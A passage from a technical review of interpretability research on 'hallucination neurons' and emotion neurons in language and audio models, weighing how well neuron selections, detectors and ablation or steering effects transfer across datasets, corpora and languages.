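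The lowest values are harder to attribute to chance. Phi-3.5-mini's AUROC of 0.256 on 192 moral items is nearly six standard deviations below 0.5 if the items were balanced. Reversing the detector's output would raise its AUROC to 0.744, so the neurons chosen on legal questions do carry information about errors on moral ones, but the direction of their relation to error doesn't carry over. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different domains involve different populations of hallucination neurons, but they don't report how much the sets chosen in different domains overlap, and a failed transfer doesn't establish that the sets differ.

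### Three sets of factual questions

Cavus and colleagues stayed within question answering. They selected neurons in Gemma 3 4B separately on TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open, and all six transfers came out above chance:

| Trained on | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.811 | 0.868 | 0.721 |
| BioASQ | 0.626 | 0.969 | 0.646 |
| NQ-Open | 0.684 | 0.809 | 0.702 |

The average score falls from 0.827 on the source dataset to 0.726 on the others. This loss of 0.10 compares with a loss of 0.22 across the six domains. Every detector spots false answers on BioASQ easily, but the BioASQ detector, which is the best on its own data, transfers worst to the other datasets. The emotion studies also show this asymmetry.

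The BioASQ detector's rankings carried over better than its cut-off, as with the NQ-Open detector on BioASQ. When it classified answers from the other two sets as true or false, its balanced accuracy was 0.502 and 0.500, about chance level. Anyone using it on either set would first need some labelled answers from that set to choose a cut-off.

### What each study counts as a hallucination

The six-domain study labels every wrong answer a hallucination. That label fits trivia, where a wrong answer is usually an invented one, but it fits less well when a model misreads a neutral sentence about quarterly sales as positive or overlooks a bug. The 0.563 result is good evidence that a handful of neurons doesn't give a general signal of error, but much weaker evidence about made-up facts, the original subject.

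On tasks with only two possible answers, a detector can also seem to predict errors when it only registers which answer the model gave. Suppose a model judges 50 wrong actions and 50 acceptable ones, and calls all the wrong ones and half of the acceptable ones wrong. All 25 of its errors are "wrong" verdicts, so a detector that registers only the verdict has an AUROC of 0.67. On a task where the pattern is reversed, the same detector would score 0.33. The study didn't check for this effect, which could produce a reversal like the one in Phi-3.5-mini even if none of the neurons were related to hallucination.

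The best transfer in the six-domain study was between law and science, at 0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both involve structured logical reasoning. But the law and science datasets, CaseHOLD and ARC-Challenge, are also the study's two factual multiple-choice tests, so the shared format may be the reason.

*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to that reading. The study used four question sets, all medical. Two consist of multiple-choice exam questions, and the other two are parts of PubMedQA, which asks yes/no questions about research papers. The researchers trained linear detectors on the neurons of one layer in each of four models. The detectors' AUROC averaged 0.77 on their own set, 0.67 on the other set with the same format, and 0.55 on sets with the other format. So detectors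 can fail within medicine about as badly as they fail between law and finance. The two PubMedQA sets share a source as well as a format, so the difference may not be due to format alone. In one model, PMC-LLaMA, the detectors hardly transferred even between sets of the same format.

Detectors can fail to transfer even when the task and format stay the same. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had models list academic references from memory, checked each field against a bibliographic database and trained linear detectors on Qwen2.5-32B's hidden states (the vectors $h$, not MLP neurons). The detectors had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92 on the field they were trained for, but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others. A detector for false author names performs near chance on false years in the same reference, perhaps because it has learned what doubtful names look like.

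The two main studies also differ in how clean their data are. Cavus and colleagues trained only on questions that the model answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none, whereas the six-domain study labels whatever answer the model happened to give. The stricter labels should make the signal easier to find, but a refusal counts as incorrect, so a question that the model always declines to answer is labelled a hallucination. Correctness is judged by a text match with the reference answer, which could also penalise a biomedical answer for using a synonym. The very high scores on BioASQ may partly reflect refusals and unusual wording, although the paper doesn't say how common these were.

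### Whether the chosen neurons are the same

Cavus and colleagues also compared the chosen neurons themselves, as part of a five-check protocol they propose for anyone who claims to have located a behaviour in a few neurons. The table shows what each check compares, which result should cause concern, and what they found in Gemma 3 4B.

| Check | Cause for concern | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with neurons outside the set | More than 30% have a correlate above 0.7 | 19 of 22 neurons |
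| Repeat selection on resampled data | Mean Jaccard overlap below 0.7 | 0.47 (TriviaQA), 0.69 (BioASQ), 0.45 (NQ-Open) |
| Selection with another penalty (L2) | Overlap below 50% | 10%, 25% and 0%, in the same order |
| Deactivation of random neurons from the same layers | An effect as large as that of the chosen neurons | Accuracy 0.482, against 0.472 for the chosen neurons (TriviaQA) |
| Selection on other datasets and models | Jaccard overlap near zero | 0.286, 0.077 and 0 between datasets |

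The paper acknowledges that the thresholds are rules of thumb. The first three checks all concern the same weakness of the L1 classifier.

The selection method picked ten neurons on TriviaQA and eight on BioASQ, with four in common, an overlap of 0.286. Two random draws of this size from 348,160 neurons would almost never share even one. TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one neuron, but BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none, so no neuron appeared in all three sets. One neuron in layer 16 was selected on both TriviaQA and BioASQ, and again when the researchers ran the selection on BioASQ in MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the model. They suggest it as a candidate for further study but did not deactivate it on its own.

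Repeat runs on one dataset overlap by 0.45 to 0.69, which is the practical upper limit for these overlaps. TriviaQA and BioASQ share roughly half as much as two runs on a single dataset would. The limit may be somewhat too high, because the resamples all come from the same questions, so a neuron that stands out by accident in the original sample tends to stand out in every resample.

NQ-Open gave only four neurons, so its overlap with TriviaQA's ten could not have been more than 4/10. The observed 0.077 is still low against that limit, but it is hard to conclude much from one shared neuron out of four. Vaddi and Vaddi found a similar ceiling when they changed only the random seed, with an average overlap of 0.467 between runs.

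Even a change in the formula for a neuron's contribution can replace almost all the selected neurons. Vankadaru and colleagues ranked the neurons of one layer by how well each one alone separates true from false answers, once using the gate values and once using the neuron's share of the block's output. The two top-50 lists had an overlap between 0.01 and 0.04, although the detectors built on the two measures nearly always had AUROCs within 0.003 of each other.

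### Why L1 makes arbitrary choices

Real neurons are similar rather than identical, and the condition that the L1 classifier meets at its optimum shows why it usually keeps one of a similar pair and drops the other. For every neuron $j$,

$$\Big|\sum_i x_{ij}\,(y_i - p_i)\Big| \le \lambda$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the neuron's value in example $i$, $y_i$ the true label and $p_i$ the classifier's predicted probability. The sum measures how closely the neuron tracks the errors that the classifier still makes. A neuron can have a non-zero weight only if its sum reaches $\lambda$ exactly.

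Say a detector includes neuron A but not neuron B, which is nearly a copy of A. A's sum is at $\lambda$. B's sum is almost the same, but if it falls even slightly short of $\lambda$, B's weight is zero. With a few different training questions, B may reach $\lambda$ while A falls short. The published list of hallucination neurons would then change, even though the detector's predictions would stay nearly the same.

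An L2 penalty adds up squared weights instead. A weight of 2 on one neuron adds 4 to the penalty, while a weight of 1 on each of two neurons adds only 2 in total, so similar neurons share the weight. Ranking neurons by L2 weight is therefore a useful check on the L1 selection. On NQ-Open, none of the four neurons selected with L1 was among the top four by L2 weight.

Close correlates only partly explain how stable the selection was. All eight BioASQ neurons had one, compared with seven of the ten TriviaQA neurons, yet BioASQ gave the most stable selection. BioASQ also had by far the strongest signal, which presumably makes the differences between similar neurons less likely to be hidden by sampling noise.

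Chen and colleagues tried to avoid the problem when they looked for neurons behind false citations. They combined the two penalties, which encourages the classifier to keep groups of similar neurons. They also repeated the selection on 20 random halves of the data and kept only neurons chosen more than 60% of the time. This left between 30 and 224 neurons with positive weights for each field, out of 1.77 million. When they shuffled the labels, no neuron passed. The procedure makes the list far more repeatable on the same kind of data but no more likely to hold on a different kind, since the resamples all come from references in computer science.

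### How different neurons can make the same detector

Suppose every neuron in a group has a correlation of $r$ with every other. Take two sets of $k$ neurons from the group, with none in common, and add up the values in each set. The correlation between the two sums is

$$\frac{k r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

For two sets of four neurons and $r = 0.7$, this is 2.8/3.1, or 0.90. Detectors built on the two sets would rank answers in much the same order, even though the sets share no neurons (a Jaccard overlap of zero). The NQ-Open detector could work on BioASQ in this way, provided the neurons are still correlated on the new questions.

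The formula also implies that two sets of 300 neurons correlate at 0.94 even when $r$ is only 0.05, as long as the classifier flips the sign of any neurons that vary in the opposite direction. So if a hallucination signal is spread thinly over much of the network, a few hundred neurons drawn at random should detect it about as well as a few hundred chosen carefully.

Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, tested whether neurons chosen on one dataset are useful on another. They chose the neurons on CounterFact, a collection of simple factual statements, by comparing each neuron's average activity at the last position of the prompt before true and before false answers. They then kept those neurons but trained a new classifier on the target dataset's labels. This separates whether the location of useful neurons carries over from whether the classifier's weights do, which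 the other studies test together.

The locations did carry over. A small neural network classifier using a few thousand neurons reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.84 on TriviaQA in three models. On TruthfulQA, whose questions cover common misconceptions, it reached 0.70 to 0.77. Classifiers that use the model's whole final-layer vector perform about as well.

But randomly chosen neurons also did well. On CounterFact itself, a few thousand of them slightly outperformed the same number of top-ranked neurons in all three models, by 0.004 to 0.015. The score ranks each neuron on its own, so many of the top-ranked neurons can carry the same information, while a random draw is more varied. The lowest-ranked neurons performed close to chance, so the choice of neurons still matters.

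Selecting neurons helps when the detector uses only a few. On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat random ones from the same layers in every model and at every size from 4 to 256 neurons, with the widest margin at the smallest sizes. On TruthfulQA, the advantage lasted up to 64 neurons in Mistral and 128 in Llama, but there was none in Qwen. The selection therefore carried over quite well to another set of factual questions, and less reliably to questions designed around common misconceptions.

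Vankadaru and colleagues report the same pattern in medicine: detectors built from chosen neurons do better with fewer than about 50 neurons, and those built from random neurons catch up by about 300. This result is less secure than it looks because it pools all four question sets. Meditron was wrong on 74% of the questions in one exam set and on under 5% in the larger PubMedQA set, so a detector can score well just by identifying which set a question came from. The published counts imply that a detector using only that information would have an AUROC of 0.77 for Meditron and 0.76 for PMC-LLaMA. The real detectors scored 0.80 and 0.77. For Llama-3.1-8B, the set alone would give 0.67 and the real detector scored 0.86, so that detector must also be picking up something about the answers. Random neurons could easily distinguish an exam question from a yes/no question about a paper, and this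 may account for most of their performance in two of the four models.

### Switching off hallucination neurons

Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of hallucination neurons by factors from 0 to 3 and measured what they call over-compliance: accepting a false premise, following misleading text, giving up a correct answer when the user doubts it, and obeying harmful instructions. Compliance generally rose with the factor, though not steadily in every model. This was not quite a test of whether switching the neurons off makes a model more accurate, as it should if they help to cause false answers. Gao and colleagues concede that simply turning the neurons up or down isn't enough to control hallucination.

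Vaddi and Vaddi measured false answers in three models, using 200 new questions per domain. Setting the neurons to zero changed the hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points within the source domain and 0.01 points in other domains. Tripling their activations changed it by at most 0.42 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, so Vaddi and Vaddi found no effect that could have transferred to other domains.

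Cavus and colleagues found small but significant effects and count them as confirmation of a causal role:

| Model and question set | Untouched | Chosen neurons at zero | Chosen neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

Deactivating the chosen neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on TriviaQA and 0.9 on BioASQ. Deactivating random neurons lowered it by 1.4 points on TriviaQA and raised it by 1.8 on BioASQ, so shifts of this size evidently occur whichever neurons one picks. Only one point of the TriviaQA drop is specific to the chosen neurons, and the BioASQ drop is smaller than the rise from random neurons. The significance test compares the chosen neurons' results with the untouched model, not with the random neurons.

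The direction of the effect is also awkward for the theory. Accuracy went down when the hallucination neurons were off, and it went down when they were doubled. That looks more like a slight general disturbance than like the removal of a cause of false answers. (The researchers kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, so some of theirs may signal true answers.)

In the medical study, steering had no significant effect in any of the 16 combinations of model and question set. Steering the chosen neurons moved the output by 0.012, and steering random ones moved it by 0.008. The 95% interval for the difference just includes zero. Some PubMedQA tests had fewer than 50 false answers and could have missed a real effect, but the exam questions had plenty of false answers and also showed no significant effect.

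The citation study has the most encouraging results. Switching off the title neurons raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%, and switching off the author neurons raised the share of correct author lists from 17.5% to 23.7%. Quadrupling the activity of the title neurons cut correct titles to 4.7%. However, each condition used only about 100 references, so a gain of six points is about six references. The effects were also not very specific. Switching off the title neurons improved year accuracy by 6 points, while switching off the year neurons reduced it by 2. In the random control, title accuracy fell by 16 points, a surprisingly large drop for so few neurons out of 1.77 million, which makes the control a doubtful basis for comparison. Chen and colleagues ran no random control for the amplification, so any group of neurons might do similar damage at four times its normal activity.

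These experiments provide much stronger evidence that hallucination neurons predict hallucinations than that they cause them. A detector can use neurons that vary with the signal even if the model doesn't rely on them, but intervening on such neurons would have little effect. If hundreds of other neurons carry the same information, removing ten may change very little.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

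If single neurons are arbitrary members of correlated groups, a better unit of analysis might transfer more reliably across datasets. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to express a model's internal vector as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept wherever it appears.

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested this with answerability, which is whether a question can be answered from what the model has been given or knows. They used ready-made autoencoders for Gemma 2 with 131,000 features each. They looked for the single feature that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions in a sample of 2,000 from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages. For comparison, they trained an ordinary linear classifier on the model's full vector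 at the same layer. They did not test individual MLP neurons, so the study can't show whether features transfer better than neurons.

On SQuAD the best features were about 80% accurate and the linear classifier about 90%. Results on other datasets varied widely. In the later of the two layers tested, several features and the classifier did well on equations with a missing variable. A few features also worked on questions about celebrities, where the classifier did badly. The features did poorly on a set of yes/no questions. When the researchers used the yes/no set for selection instead, nearly all the results got worse. The unanswerable questions in that set are mismatched with their passages, so a feature that detects mismatches would do well there even if it had little to do with answerability in general.

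The linear classifier was no more reliable. It did well on SQuAD itself, but its results on the other datasets varied strongly across ten different training samples of SQuAD. Two earlier comparisons that Heindrich and colleagues cite, one on detecting questions about bioweapons and one on a range of classification tasks, also found that features do better in some settings and worse in others.

Selecting features on each dataset separately always found one with an accuracy above 80%. In the earlier layer, though, the good features for equations, celebrities and yes/no questions were different from the ones selected on SQuAD. Combining up to five features raised accuracy on SQuAD but gave no improvement over the best single feature on the other datasets. As with neurons, results on a single dataset don't show which of the good features will also work on others.

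## Switching off emotion neurons on a speech corpus they were not found on

The effect of switching off emotion neurons partly carries over to speech from other collections. Zhao and colleagues tested this, but their study doesn't make clear how much of the effect carries over. A follow-up by the same group contains numbers that help estimate it. The effect is much larger than that of switching off hallucination neurons, which hardly changes how often a model answers falsely.

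### How the three-corpus study worked

Zhao and colleagues posted the study in January 2026 and published it at the ACL conference in July. It covers three models: Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3. It uses MELD, whose clips come from a television series, as well as IEMOCAP and MSP-Podcast. The three corpora share four emotion labels: anger, happiness, neutral and sadness. Each has a fifth label, which is frustration in IEMOCAP and surprise in MSP-Podcast and MELD.

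The model is given a clip and picks one of five numbered emotions. The researchers shuffled the numbering for every clip so that a bias toward answering "1" could not favour any emotion. The test sets contain 200 clips per emotion in IEMOCAP and MELD, and 500 per emotion in MSP-Podcast. Random guessing would score 20%, and the unmodified models scored between 44.9% and 64.6%.

The researchers found the neurons using correctly classified clips from outside the test sets, up to 200 per emotion in IEMOCAP and MELD and up to 1,000 in MSP-Podcast. Far fewer clips would have been enough, since the effect of switching off the neurons levelled off quickly as the researchers added clips. Switching off more than the usual 0.5% of neurons impaired recognition of the matching emotion more, but also that of the other emotions.

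Because the selector uses only clips that the model answered correctly, the true emotion and the model's answer are the same in every clip it counts. A neuron that responds to angry voices therefore gets the same activation probabilities as one that becomes active whenever the model is about to answer "anger", and the selector can't separate them. The second kind could influence answers on any corpus that offers "anger" as an option, regardless of how the speech sounds.

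### Results on the corpus the neurons came from

This table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the three corpora. The first number in each pair is the change for the matching emotion, and the second is the average change for the others. Random masks have no matching emotion.

| Model | Random | Frequency | Entropy | MAD | ConAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | +0.3 | −7.6 / −7.3 | +1.0 / 0.0 | −13.1 / +0.2 | −13.5 / +1.8 |
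| Kimi-Audio | −0.5 | +0.3 / −0.6 | −0.8 / −0.9 | −13.6 / −1.3 | −11.7 / +0.4 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | −0.1 | −34.6 / −35.3 | −6.5 / −1.9 | −15.2 / −2.0 | −14.6 / +0.7 |

Only MAD and ConAct select neurons that, when zeroed, impair recognition of the matching emotion but not the others in all three models. Zeroing the frequency selector's neurons severely impairs Audio Flamingo 3 and barely affects Kimi-Audio, regardless of which emotion they were selected for. The entropy selector's neurons show some emotion specificity in Audio Flamingo 3 and none in the other two models.

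The averages hide a large spread between corpora in one of the models. These are the self-cross gaps for ConAct:

| Model | IEMOCAP | MELD | MSP-Podcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | −14.9 | −23.0 | −7.8 |
| Kimi-Audio | −13.1 | −10.8 | −12.3 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | −14.1 | −16.8 | −15.1 |

On MELD, zeroing the matching neurons took Qwen2.5-Omni-7B from 45.3% to 25.7%, not far above guessing. On MSP-Podcast it went from 44.9% to 37.5%. The starting levels are almost the same, so a lack of accuracy to lose can't explain the difference. In the other two models the gaps vary by less than three points. (A few cells in the published per-corpus tables repeat another model's values, but the MAD and ConAct gaps agree with the averages.)

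A drop in accuracy on angry clips means that the model answers "anger" for fewer of them, but it may still tell anger from other emotions as well as before. Suppose it answers "anger" for 90 of 200 angry clips and, wrongly, for 80 of 800 others. A mask that makes the model less likely to answer "anger" might remove a third of these answers, 30 correct and 27 wrong. Accuracy on anger then falls by 15 points. If 14 of the 27 other clips now get their correct label, accuracy on the other emotions rises by 1.75 points. These changes are very close to the real result for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, yet in this example the share of "anger" answers that are correct stays at 53%. To distinguish this case from a real loss of discrimination, one would need to know not only the accuracy changes but also how often the model wrongly answers "anger" before and after masking.

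Steering with MAD or ConAct masks raised accuracy on the matching emotion by 2 to 3 points and lowered it slightly on the other emotions. Choosing the mask requires knowing the correct answer, so this gain doesn't amount to better emotion recognition. The researchers also tried three methods that don't require the answer: amplifying the neurons for the model's own first answer, amplifying each emotion's neurons in proportion to how active they already are, and amplifying all of them together. The best of these added 0.9 points in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and 1.0 in Audio Flamingo 3. With the same settings, all three lowered Kimi-Audio's accuracy, by 0.1 to 3.2 points.

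### The same masks on another corpus

To test transfer, Zhao and colleagues took the ConAct masks they had made for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on one corpus and zeroed those neurons while the model classified clips from another. Most pairs of corpora share four emotions, and MELD and MSP-Podcast share five. Counting both directions, this gives 26 cases in which a mask for an emotion is tested on the same emotion in a new corpus.

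In all six directions, switching off the neurons tended to hurt performance on the matching emotion more than on the others. The effect stayed strong for some pairs of corpora, weakened considerably for others, and for some transferred well in only one direction. The paper concludes that many of these neurons help compute emotion rather than reflecting the quirks of one corpus.

This evidence is more limited than the evidence from within each corpus. It covers one model and one selector, and the paper presents it as heatmaps, four in the main text and two in the appendix, without a table of self-cross gaps. It also lacks a separate random control, but that matters less because a random mask has no source corpus, and random masks changed accuracy by less than a point on every corpus.

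Single cells in such a heatmap are noisy. If a mask turns a share $b$ of $n$ clips from right to wrong and a share $c$ from wrong to right, the standard error of the change in accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With $b = 0.15$, $c = 0.05$ and 200 clips, the standard error is 3.1 points, so a measured drop of 10 points has a 95% interval of about 4 to 16. With the 500 clips of MSP-Podcast, the interval is about 6 to 14. A pattern that recurs across 26 cells is fairly reliable, but a weak result for one emotion in one direction could easily be chance.

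How well an effect appears to transfer also depends on what it is compared with. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B has a gap of −23.0 on MELD with MELD's own masks and −7.8 on MSP-Podcast with that corpus's own masks. If the IEMOCAP masks produced a gap of −8 on both corpora, transfer would look equal from the raw numbers, but the masks would have about a third of the native masks' effect on MELD and all of it on MSP-Podcast.

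The multilingual study allows such a comparison. Zhao and colleagues made ConAct masks from eight corpora in eight languages and tried each mask on every corpus, in four models. Averaging their published gaps under deactivation gives:

| Model | Own corpus (8 pairs) | Another corpus (56 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | −4.9 | −3.7 |
| Kimi-Audio | −11.0 | −9.5 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | −3.4 | −3.8 |
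| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | −5.1 | −3.4 |

Kimi-Audio keeps 86% of the effect on a new corpus, Audio Flamingo 3 keeps 77% and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B keeps 66%, even though the language also changes. The January heatmaps show Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which has the weakest average transfer of the four models, so heatmaps for the others would probably have shown stronger transfer. MiniCPM-o-4.5 seems to keep more than 100% because its gaps depend heavily on the target corpus. For example, it recognises so little emotion in the Polish corpus that no single-corpus mask produces a gap beyond −1.5 there.

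The averages again combine widely varying results. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the masks from MSP-Podcast have a gap of −11.6 on the Mandarin corpus, slightly larger than the −10.5 on MSP-Podcast itself. The Urdu masks have a gap of +2.3 on the Polish corpus, so they hurt the matching emotion less than the wrong masks did. The Polish masks hardly work even on the Polish corpus.

Still, the effects carry over much better than the lists of neurons, which barely overlap between languages. Either the few shared neurons account for much of the effect, or different neurons can have the same function, as with the hallucination detectors.

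Changing the test can affect the result as much as changing the corpus. Audio Flamingo 3 has a gap of −15.1 in the January study and −7.4 in the multilingual one, although both made and tested ConAct masks of the same relative size on MSP-Podcast. The later study offered fear instead of surprise as the fifth option, chose the neurons from at most 50 clips per emotion, and tested on fewer clips. The model recognised only 11% of the fearful clips, so switching off neurons could not lower that figure much, which probably explains part of the difference. Gaps from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

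It is also somewhat unclear what carries over. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that current audio-language models rely heavily on the words and make little use of the voice. When only the voice carries the emotion, they perform close to chance. Some anger neurons may therefore respond to angry wording, which occurs in both television dialogue and podcasts. Transfer between languages counts against simple word matching, but neurons in a model that understands both languages could still respond to the meaning of the words. Testing the neurons on clips of the same sentence spoken with different emotions would show whether they respond to the words or the voice.

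### The dispute over neutral

In the January transfer test, neutral was the least reliable category. Masking its neurons often had a small effect, or affected other emotions more than neutral. Zhao and colleagues suspected that no single set of neutral neurons carries over between corpora. A model may answer "neutral" when the evidence for every other emotion falls below some threshold, and that threshold may depend on the corpus.

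Their follow-up of August 2026 appears to find the opposite. Zhao and colleagues split a neuron's activation probability for emotion $e$ in corpus $c$ into four parts, plus sampling noise:

$$P^{(c,e)} = m + u^{(c)} + b^{(e)} + \gamma^{(c,e)}$$

Here $m$ is the neuron's average, $u$ is how much more active it is in that corpus overall, $b$ is the effect of the emotion that all corpora share, and $\gamma$ is what the emotion adds in that corpus only. The invariant share is the variance of $b$ divided by the sum of the variances of $b$ and $\gamma$. If neutral speech raises a neuron's activation probability by 0.20 in one corpus and has no effect in another, the shared effect is 0.10 and the deviations are +0.10 and −0.10, so the invariant share for neutral is $0.01/(0.01+0.01)$, or 0.5.

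Averaged over the four models, neutral had the highest invariant share (0.52), followed by fear (0.50), anger and sadness (both 0.43), and happiness (0.41). Yet masking neutral neurons had weaker and more variable effects than masking those for anger, happiness or sadness. The paper attributes this to neutral being a default answer, which a model can still give without the neurons that signal neutral speech. MiniCPM-o-4.5, for example, calls almost everything neutral, so it gets 98.8% of neutral clips right but only 0.8% of fearful ones.

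Both findings can be true, because the invariant share describes the neurons' activity and the transfer test measures the model's answers. For example, the model might give each option a score and pick the highest, with the neutral neurons adding 1 to the score for "neutral" on neutral clips in every corpus, so that their activity is perfectly invariant. Zeroing them would change no answers in a corpus where "neutral" leads the runner-up by 3, but it would change the answers in a corpus with livelier speech where "neutral" leads by only 0.5. On this account, a default answer and a corpus-dependent decision rule are much the same thing, because the default wins by a different margin in each corpus.

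Defaulting to "neutral" does not explain the January result, however, because that result comes from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which got only 21% of neutral clips right across the twelve languages of the follow-up and 25% on MSP-Podcast. Guessing among the five options would get about 20% right, and a model that answered "neutral" by default would score far higher. Its invariant share for neutral is only 0.34, so about two-thirds of the neutral-related variation in its neurons is specific to a corpus. The average of 0.52 comes mostly from the other models.

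Two other explanations fit this model better. Its accuracy on neutral clips is already low, so even a perfect mask could not reduce it much. Also, the selector uses only correctly classified clips, so the neutral neurons come from the minority of neutral clips that the model recognises, and these may be unusual in different ways in each corpus. Both explanations are uncertain because the January test offered surprise or frustration instead of fear, and the model may have done better on neutral there. A low invariant share doesn't settle the question either, because the model's share for anger is lower still, at 0.23, and anger generally shows strong effects.

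### Steering emotion in generated speech

Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models*, applied the same method to models that generate speech. The model receives a sentence spoken in a neutral tone and must repeat it word for word with a different emotion. All the speech comes from one corpus, ESD, in which ten English speakers read the same 350 sentences in each of five emotions.

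The researchers counted activations only for successful attempts. An attempt succeeded if an automatic emotion recogniser heard the target emotion and the word error rate was at most 15%. They chose neurons with ConAct from up to 50 successes per emotion and then doubled the neurons' activity. Two automatic judges, the recogniser emotion2vec and the model Qwen3-Omni, rated the results. The table gives the change in how often each judge heard the target emotion, in percentage points:

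| Model | Matching mask (emotion2vec / Qwen3-Omni) | Other masks (same order) | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | +4.3 / +3.6 | +0.3 / −0.1 | 19.0% → 29.7% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | −0.2 / +0.4 | −0.1 / +0.1 | 3.0% → 3.0% |
| Kimi-Audio | +1.2 / +7.7 | −0.2 / +1.0 | 2.8% → 4.7% |

Steering works in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and has almost no effect in MiniCPM-o 4.5. In Kimi-Audio, the size of the gain depends on which model judges the output. The judges disagree even about speech generated without steering. When Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was supposed to sound happy, emotion2vec labeled 45.4% of its outputs as happy and Qwen3-Omni labeled 10.1%.

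Larger gains came with more word errors. Increasing activity by 50% in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B left the word error rate at 20.7% but added only 2.0 or 1.1 points, depending on the judge. Tripling the activity added 8.9 or 20.7 points but raised the word error rate to 204%. A rate above 100% means more errors than words in the original sentence, so the model was largely saying something else.

Twenty people compared 100 pairs of clips from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and preferred the version steered with the milder doubling in 62% of cases and the untouched one in 27%. The preference for the steered version was strongest for happiness, at 69%, and weakest for anger, at 54%.

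The test on new speakers gave almost the reverse order. The gain for anger persisted, the gain for surprise shrank, and sadness dropped noticeably. The effect for happiness was close to zero or slightly negative. With only two new speakers, the ranking of the emotions may not mean much. But both speakers belong to the same corpus and read the same sentences, including the 200 used to choose the neurons. A different corpus would be a much larger change, and the effect of the happiness neurons did not carry over even to these speakers.

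A neuron in this study could also be selected because it responds to the emotion's name in the instruction, even if it has nothing to do with how the emotion sounds. A neuron that responds to the word "angry" would be more active in the angry attempts, and doubling its activity might have the same effect as a firmer instruction. That effect should be equally strong for any speaker, so the weaker results for happiness and sadness on new voices hint that at least some of the chosen neurons depend on the voice.

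Zhao and colleagues also chose the neurons a second time, using successes approved by human listeners instead of by the automatic recogniser. The two sets had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.118, ranging from 0.071 for surprise to 0.217 for anger. The second set still produced gains of 3.2 and 2.9 points according to the two judges, and the word error rate rose less, to 24.6%. Without a repeat selection using the same kind of judge, it's unclear how much of the difference between the sets comes from using human listeners and how much from having just 50 examples per emotion.

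The neurons used to produce an emotion are probably not the ones used to recognise it. In the recognition study, the chosen neurons were concentrated in layer 0, layers 6 to 8 and layers 19 to 22 of each model. In the speech-generation study, those of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B were concentrated in layers 11 to 15. The comparison is loose because the corpora and labels also differ, and Zhao and colleagues list transfer from recognition to speech generation as an open question. Location also matters within the generating model, since steering had no specific effect when the researchers repeated the procedure in the separate module that turns the model's output into sound.

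*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) reports that emotional variation is spread over many features of a speech model, and that changing a small subset of them is enough to control the emotion. If any of many small subsets is enough, this could explain how two sets with so few neurons in common both work.

### Emotion neurons in text models

Studies have also found emotion neurons in text models, often using artificial data. In *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?* (2025), Lee, Lee and colleagues used synthetic dialogues labelled with six basic emotions and found a distinct group of neurons for each. Synthetic dialogues are probably more uniform than real ones, so the groups may look less distinct in ordinary conversation.

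*Do LLMs “Feel”?* (2026) uses input texts without any emotion words, so the chosen neurons can't simply be responding to words like "furious" or "delighted". The researchers looked for emotion directions that stay stable across contexts, then intervened to find the neurons and attention heads that produce them. The selection therefore includes a check for stability, but only across contexts from the same controlled dataset.

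Switching neurons off may not always be a reliable test. *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary masking sometimes has counterintuitive effects and proposes an adaptive form of masking instead. The positive gaps in the multilingual speech study, where switching off an emotion's own neurons did less harm than switching off another emotion's, may be an example of such effects.

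*Lost in Activations* (Singh, De Clercq and Lefever, 2026) found that in multilingual encoders for detecting emotion, some neurons respond to emotion consistently across languages while others specialise in one. These encoders work on written text, so differences in microphones or tone of voice can't be the only reason emotion neurons fail to carry over.

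## How labels, recordings and speaking style change which neurons are chosen

Zhao and colleagues, who studied three corpora, name speaking style, acoustic conditions and annotation practice as likely reasons why emotion neurons transfer unevenly. All three affect the activation probabilities used to select neurons. The original papers on IEMOCAP, MELD and MSP-Podcast give enough detail to work out how.

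### Three ways to collect emotional speech

*IEMOCAP* (Busso, Bulut and colleagues, 2008) contains recordings of ten actors in five pairs. They performed three short plays and improvised around set situations, such as an airline offering a furious passenger $50 for a lost bag worth three times as much. The clips in *MELD* (Poria, Hazarika and colleagues, 2018) come from the sitcom *Friends*, and those in *The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (Busso, Lotfian and colleagues, 2025) come from about 6,000 podcasts, talk shows and lectures.

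| | IEMOCAP | MELD | MSP-Podcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 10,039 turns | 13,708 utterances | 267,905 turns |
| Speakers | 10 | Six main characters and many minor ones | More than 3,600 |
| Average words per clip | 11.4 | 8.0 | 15.9 |
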